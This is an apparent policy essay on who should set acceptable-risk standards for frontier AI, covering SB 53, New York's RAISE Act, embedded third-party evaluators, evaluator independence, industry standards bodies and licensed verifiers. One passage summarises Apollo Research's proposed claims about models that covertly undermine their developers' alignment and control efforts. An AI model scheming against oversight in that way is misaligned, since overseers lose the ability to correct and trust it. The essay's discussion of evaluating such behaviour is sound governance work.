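California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and applies safeguards. It must follow the framework and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

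*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind California's law. If governments regulate early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be seriously harmed. California chose to collect evidence now and use it to write better laws later. It trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

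An investigator can use results to check a company's claim that its model stayed below a threshold, or logs to check that a filter was running. But if a company says it considers a 1-in-100 chance of disaster acceptable, there is nothing to verify, because the statement is a choice. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that lies about its risks or breaks its own framework, but can't reject the framework for tolerating too much danger.

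The legislature made one important value judgment when it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic and OpenAI now use similar figures for regulatory purposes, far below those in OpenAI's older framework. The law can therefore change what companies look for, though they still decide how likely a catastrophe has to be before they stop.

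An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by banning developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. His main objections were that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended the "trust but verify" approach.

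New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. New York also has a new office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. These differences should help officials learn about problems sooner, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi.

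"Unreasonable" is vague, and a developer might not have known in advance what a court would allow. But judges and juries apply the same idea in lawsuits over careless driving and defective products. A ban of this kind would have let someone outside the company say that its standard was too low. Without it, the two states have more predictable rules but less power to reject a bad standard.

### The White House accord

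The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

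Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check itself, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. At an AI developer, they might include a rule that anyone who switches off a safety filter must leave a record. Such a rule might have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters much sooner. But controls only show whether a company is doing what it intended. An auditor could confirm that the safety team applied its threshold correctly to every model without ever asking whether the threshold was safe enough.

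The accord's effect therefore depends largely on who writes the minimum standards and whether they cover the acceptable level of risk as well as the procedures. If the companies write them, the accord will add checks, but the companies will still choose the standard being checked. If federal officials write them, the officials could make part of that choice publicly and explain it. Even then, a company could leave a voluntary accord more easily than it could avoid complying with a law.

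### Why lawmakers left the level of risk open

Lawmakers in the EU and the US states have mostly required developers to state a standard but left its content to them, particularly the acceptable level of risk. However, California defined how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, and the EU Code lists four dangers that developers may not ignore. The EU also puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least on paper, and its officials can step in if they find the developer's case unconvincing. Developers also keep most of the control over the baseline.

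Legislatures have good reasons to be cautious about fixing that level in law. The Code states that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a legislature can't easily update a technical rule every few months. Checking whether a company meets a limit would also be much harder for a rare AI catastrophe than it was for honey bees.

California's argument for waiting is less convincing for questions about values, because more evidence won't settle them. Legislators could discuss now how many deaths to risk for the benefits of a new model, and they would probably have to do so later anyway.

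The plan to learn from companies' disclosures also depends on whether regulators can compare them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that developers use different methods, baselines and formats when they evaluate biological risk. If one company compares its model with the internet and another uses last year's chatbots, officials may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous, even if both reports are honest. Regulators could require a common baseline before deciding how much risk to allow, and would then have better evidence for that decision.

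## Who should answer for the standard

Existing laws mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators, an industry body, licensed private verifiers, a regulator or a panel of citizens could decide instead. Whoever decides should know the models well, gain nothing from being lenient, have some right to accept risks on other people's behalf, and keep up with new releases. None of the candidates is strong on all four.

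### Developers that publish their standard

Some people would leave the choice of standard to developers, who know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks. They add that publishing the standard pushes developers to choose well, because employees, customers and investors can compare it with other companies' standards.

The evidence for that kind of pressure is mixed even in simple cases. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the question in 2019 with more data and found no good evidence that the grades had caused the fall. Diners who see a poor grade can eat elsewhere, but people can't avoid an engineered virus by declining to use the model that helped to make it.

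The bigger problem is that the company earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the risk. A catastrophe would ruin the company too, but a company can't lose more than it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would pay at most a tenth of the cost.

Few experts want developers to decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average agreement, at −1.43.

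### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Supporters argue that a model's danger depends partly on how the company uses and controls it internally, so testing from outside misses some of that danger. An independent evaluator could also report what conclusions the unpublished evidence supports. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous embedded evaluation, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

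The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published an open letter on the subject in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent of frontier companies, which may not own them or make payment depend on their findings.
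2. Companies should use several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of employees.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods and findings, subject only to limited redactions, and be able to speak directly to the board.
4. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

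The second condition would put expert splits on the public record, which neither OpenAI's framework nor the EU Code requires.

The companies have accepted some of this. Since October, six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

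Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access, which is well short of continuous assessment. But OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This matters because a finding of no problems means much less when the evaluators weren't allowed to look everywhere. Redactions matter too, as METR found at Anthropic in November.

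### How independent are the evaluators?

The Forum already had a standard for independence, AEF-1, published in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps.

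One is about timing. The question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Somebody who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures, so METR told its readers more than the checklist required, which another evaluator might not do.

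The other gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work. Still, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

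Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that many of the Forum's twelve members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research, and that staff move between evaluators, charities and AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts. For example, one lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR says that the researcher joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier labs.

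These complaints concern opposite biases, since ties to industry might make an evaluator too lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might make it too strict. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right that a ban on everyone with recent ties would exclude many of the best candidates. That is a good argument for the cardiologists' rule, which lets such people contribute their knowledge but not vote.

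Who chooses and pays the evaluator may matter more than any checklist. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the central fund.

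Two proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have frontier companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first share. A pooled fund would make it harder for a single company to punish an evaluator. But the Frontier Model Forum is the companies' own association, so if it controlled the fund, the industry would still decide which evaluators could afford to operate.

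### Should evaluators choose the standard?

Evaluators mostly describe their job as checking what a developer claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments may help confirm safety claims and supplement a company's expertise. Apollo Research goes a little further and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the claims.

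A day after publishing that proposal, Apollo suggested what the claims should be. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about models that covertly undermine their developers' attempts to align and control them. To continue developing frontier AI safely, it says, a developer must be able to claim with confidence that:

1. training did not reward such subversion;
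2. strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
3. the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally;
4. the developer would detect reasoning about it.

This is a normative standard. Under the third claim, no attempt is acceptable, however minor, while the second leaves open how strong the evaluations must be. Both choices are defensible, and Apollo is well qualified to suggest them because it knows more about this danger than most legislators and can revise its list faster than any of them.

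However, nobody elected Apollo, and it has no authority to accept a risk for the public. An evaluator that wrote the standard would also have an interest in defending it rather than asking whether it still makes sense. Supporters of letting evaluators write the standard can reply that evaluators who only measure a model against the developer's own criteria lend credibility to criteria that may be too weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

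Evaluators can avoid that without becoming the decision-holder. They can propose standards, criticise a developer's, and report whether the model would pass a stricter one, but somebody else has to choose the standard and enforce it. Miranda Bogen of the same organisation says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen also wants compulsory repairs when a model fails and a "clear allocation of responsibilities".

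### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Hassabis argued that AI is advancing so fast that testing has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". The companies have the necessary experts, and a shared body could update its tests faster than a government agency. If every company had to pass the same tests, none would lose business by being careful.

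FINRA is a private organisation that brokers pay for, but the government oversees it. Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules after public comment. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If an AI body had no such public agency behind it, its members could leave when a rule became expensive.

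FINRA's predecessor shows why the public agency matters. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The industry's self-regulator, which also owned Nasdaq, had not stopped it. The SEC investigated, criticised the organisation in a 1996 report and forced it to reform. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that the combined system worked in the end, though it took outside researchers and a government agency.

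Elon Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement, in which American and Chinese labs test each other's models. The labs have the knowledge to do this, but each would have a reason to fail its rivals' models, or to pass them in return for the same favour.

### The dispute over perplexity

A shared standard also needs something to measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

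Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose the text has three words, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because any lab can calculate it easily, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

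Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That method rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A lab close to the limit could therefore keep improving its models without crossing it.

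Kaplan's objections are strong if perplexity is the only test, but they matter less if perplexity is used to decide which models need a closer look. Koessler and colleagues recommend using another crude measure, the amount of computing power used to train a model, as an initial filter. They would not use it to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Even if the labs agreed on how to measure perplexity, someone would still have to decide where to set each limit and which safeguards are "adequate". Neither side's argument about measurement settles that normative standard.

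### Licensed private verifiers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to divide the work in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their argument is roughly this:

1. Governments have the authority to decide what outcomes the public should get, but lack the expertise and speed to write good technical rules for AI.
2. AI companies have the expertise, but not the authority.
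3. Private firms would build up the expertise if companies had to pay for their services.
4. So governments should set the outcomes, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require each AI company to hire one.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences. Such firms may soon have more work. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California and dozens of countries want AI audits to be mandatory.

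A company that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Clark and Hadfield propose that the government monitor outcomes and have the power to close a regulator that fails. This should work for frequent harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator lets each of its ten clients run ten times that risk. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the regulator would probably have a perfect record when the government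 came to renew its licence.

A government could instead check the verifiers' work directly, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could give the same model to a second verifier, or plant a known fault in a model and see whether the verifier finds it. It could also assign verifiers at random, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators efficient. That trade-off seems worthwhile for catastrophic risks.

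### Regulators and legislatures

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define how much risk is acceptable. Companies already accept some risk on society's behalf whenever they release a model. Setting the limit involves judgments such as how to value a human life, how much to care about future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A public authority has a better claim than a company to make them. Koessler and colleagues would start the discussion early because people will find it hard to agree.

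Regulators also know some things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies may have information about how many groups want a biological weapon and how capable those groups are. A developer needs this information to turn a capability threshold into a level of risk, and for now it has to guess.

A regulator with the legitimacy to set the standard still has to choose a number. Koessler and colleagues found three common methods: looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving; copying another industry; and weighing costs against benefits. The resulting limits vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a chance of 1 in a million a year, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations allows 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

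A regulator must also decide how many dangers one limit covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. The rules later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. A regulator that allowed a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk from each of the four dangers in the EU Code would accept a total of about 4 in 10,000, and could easily do so without noticing.

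Governments have been slow to act. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU announced in May 2024 that they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI before a summit in France. The summit took place in February 2025 and produced no thresholds. The White House has preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. One official told Curi that if the companies think the situation is so dire, they can "throttle their models" themselves.

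Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more regulation in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

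David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies do sometimes support rules that only they can afford to follow. Legislators can reduce that danger by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California did. Subtler capture would be harder to prevent. An agency that depends on the labs for information might also adopt their idea of acceptable risk.

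Legislatures are suited to decisions like how long the waiting period should be. A longer wait gives people more time to find a dangerous flaw but delays any benefits of the next model. A legislator can weigh 60 days against 90 without knowing how to train a model. The power to block training is harder to legislate, because an official who uses it has to decide how much risk is too much. If Congress created that power without setting a level of risk, or at least naming who must set one, it would repeat the problem the FDA had with "reasonably likely".

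Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 did not want governments to decide alone either, though their opposition was mild.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
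| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The survey is a useful guide to expert opinion but weak support for letting a panel decide. Fewer than half of the people invited took part, and most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of policy experts. The respondents agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set, and the panel they favoured would include companies. A mixed panel also has the problem of many hands, because each member can blame the others for a bad choice. Having the panel advise a named official would keep most of its benefit and make one person answerable for the result.

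### Public deliberation

Supporters of public deliberation argue that the people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it to accept. They see this as a question about values, on which experts have no special authority. They also argue that ordinary people can answer it sensibly if they have time to hear the evidence and discuss it, and that a random sample of the public has no financial stake in any company.

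An open invitation to comment is a poor substitute. Schuett and colleagues report both a survey of experts and a public consultation on AI thresholds, which ran on an OECD website for about two months. The consultation drew 45 people, at least three of whom had also answered the survey. The experts valued the public's input (0.66) less than anyone else's, and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

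In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a set of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had already written. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more.

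Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias. The project had a small lasting effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights.

The exercise shows that members of the public can help write a standard in a form a developer can use, but not that they can settle a hard choice about risk. The organisers looked for statements that most people supported, and so set aside the disagreements that a decision-holder would have to resolve. Nobody asked the participants how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for faster medical research. Anthropic also chose the question and decided what to do with the answer.

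A better test would give a random sample of people several days, briefings from experts who disagree, and one specific choice. Critics would still say that whoever writes the briefings can steer the result, so the organisers could have opposing experts approve the materials and then publish them. They wouldn't need to repeat the exercise for each new model, because the acceptable level of risk changes much more slowly than the tests do.

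### Who would fix the ratio

In the earlier example, a model had a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the verdict depended on whether releasing a dangerous model is 20 or 200 times as bad as withholding a safe one. At 2%, releasing and withholding have the same expected harm at a ratio of 49 to 1, so any higher ratio means withholding the model.

A developer that sets its own standard chooses the ratio of the damage from releasing a dangerous model to the loss from withholding a safe one, probably without writing it down. Suppose the right ratio for society is 200 to 1, but the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage and would lose as much as society if it withheld a safe model. If it counts only its own losses, it will use 20 to 1 and release the model, even if it is honest and has its facts right.

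Evaluators that only measure would supply the 2% and leave the ratio to the developer. If they also wrote the standard, they would choose the ratio, and the public would have no way to remove them. Members of an industry body would negotiate the ratio. If membership were voluntary, they would probably have to settle for a ratio close to what the least cautious of the important members would accept, because that member could otherwise leave.

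With licensed verifiers, the government would set the ratio, but the verifier would estimate the probability. Under a 200-to-1 ratio, the cut-off is about 0.5%, so a verifier that wanted to please a client could report 0.4% when its real estimate was 2%. The model would then be released as if the government had chosen a ratio below 49 to 1. Anyone who measures risk for somebody else could do the same, so a public standard needs independent measurement.

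A regulator or legislature would choose the ratio openly, or at least have to defend the limit it implies. Citizens could choose it too, but someone would have to combine their answers. If three members of a panel say 20 and two say 200, the model is released under the median, which is 20, but withheld under the mean, which is 92. As with expert ratings, the aggregation rule has to be chosen before the answers are collected.

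### A one-page decision record

Whoever decides could record the choice of standard on a single page. The entries below are for a hypothetical model with the same 2% estimate.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | Don't release the model to everyone if there is more than a 0.5% chance that it gives novices serious help with a known pathogen. This treats releasing a dangerous model as about 200 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The baseline is the internet without AI. The estimate is the median of nine experts' answers. |
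| Alternatives rejected | A 20-to-1 ratio, because it ignores most of the harm to people who aren't customers. Rival models as the baseline, because the standard would fall whenever theirs did. |
| Dissents | On the facts: two experts put the chance below 0.5%, because the trial used trained biologists and not novices. On the standard: one accepts the 2% estimate but prefers 20 to 1, because a delay would slow vaccine research. |
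| Decision-holder | The name and office of the person who chose the standard, and of the person who applied it, if different. |
| Reasons | The median estimate was 2%, four times the limit. The proposed filters might reduce it, but nobody has yet tested them against skilled attackers. Vetted researchers can use the model in the meantime. |
| Review date | In six months, or earlier if new tests of the filters are ready. |
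| Route of challenge | Anyone affected can object within 60 days to an independent panel, which can see the full file and order a new decision. |

The decision-holder should complete and date the first two entries before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise the page could become a justification for a choice already made, like Woodcock's memo on eteplirsen. At the review, a better trial might persuade the two experts who doubt this one, but probably not the expert who prefers 20 to 1.

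Such a page would be evidence against the company after an accident, as its lawyers might point out, and some companies would therefore write as vaguely as possible. A regulator could reject any record that lacks a level of risk or a name. Courts could also treat an honest, well-reasoned record as evidence that the company had taken care, which would give it a reason to be specific. Any dangerous details can stay in a confidential file.

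### The designs against the three tests

A decision record would improve any of these designs, but it can't give a decision-holder authority they lack or give the public a right to be heard. The table compares the designs without a decision record.

| Design | Explicit? | Attributable? | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that publish their standard | Partly. They publish capability thresholds but usually no acceptable level of risk. | Partly. Some name an office for the final decision, but not for each threshold. | Barely. Outsiders can object, but the company decides. |
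| Evaluators that only measure | No, though they can point out what the developer left unwritten. | No. The developer still chooses. | Indirectly. Their reports give challengers evidence. |
| Evaluators that choose the standard | Yes, if they publish it. | Yes, to the evaluator. | Barely. They owe the public no hearing. |
| Industry standards body | Yes, for its rules and tests. | Partly. Members share the decision. | Only if a public agency reviews its rules, as the SEC does for FINRA. |
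| Licensed private verifiers | Yes, if the government states the outcome precisely. | Yes for the outcome, less so for how a verifier interprets it. | Yes for the outcome, through the courts. A verifier's decisions would need a separate appeal. |
| Regulator or legislature | Yes, if it states a level of risk and doesn't just say "unreasonable". | Yes, to an official or a recorded vote. | Yes, through courts and elections, but slowly. |
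| Public deliberation | Yes, if the organisers publish the question, the briefings and the result. | Only if a named official accepts or rejects the advice. | Participants can argue during the process. Others need that official to answer them. |
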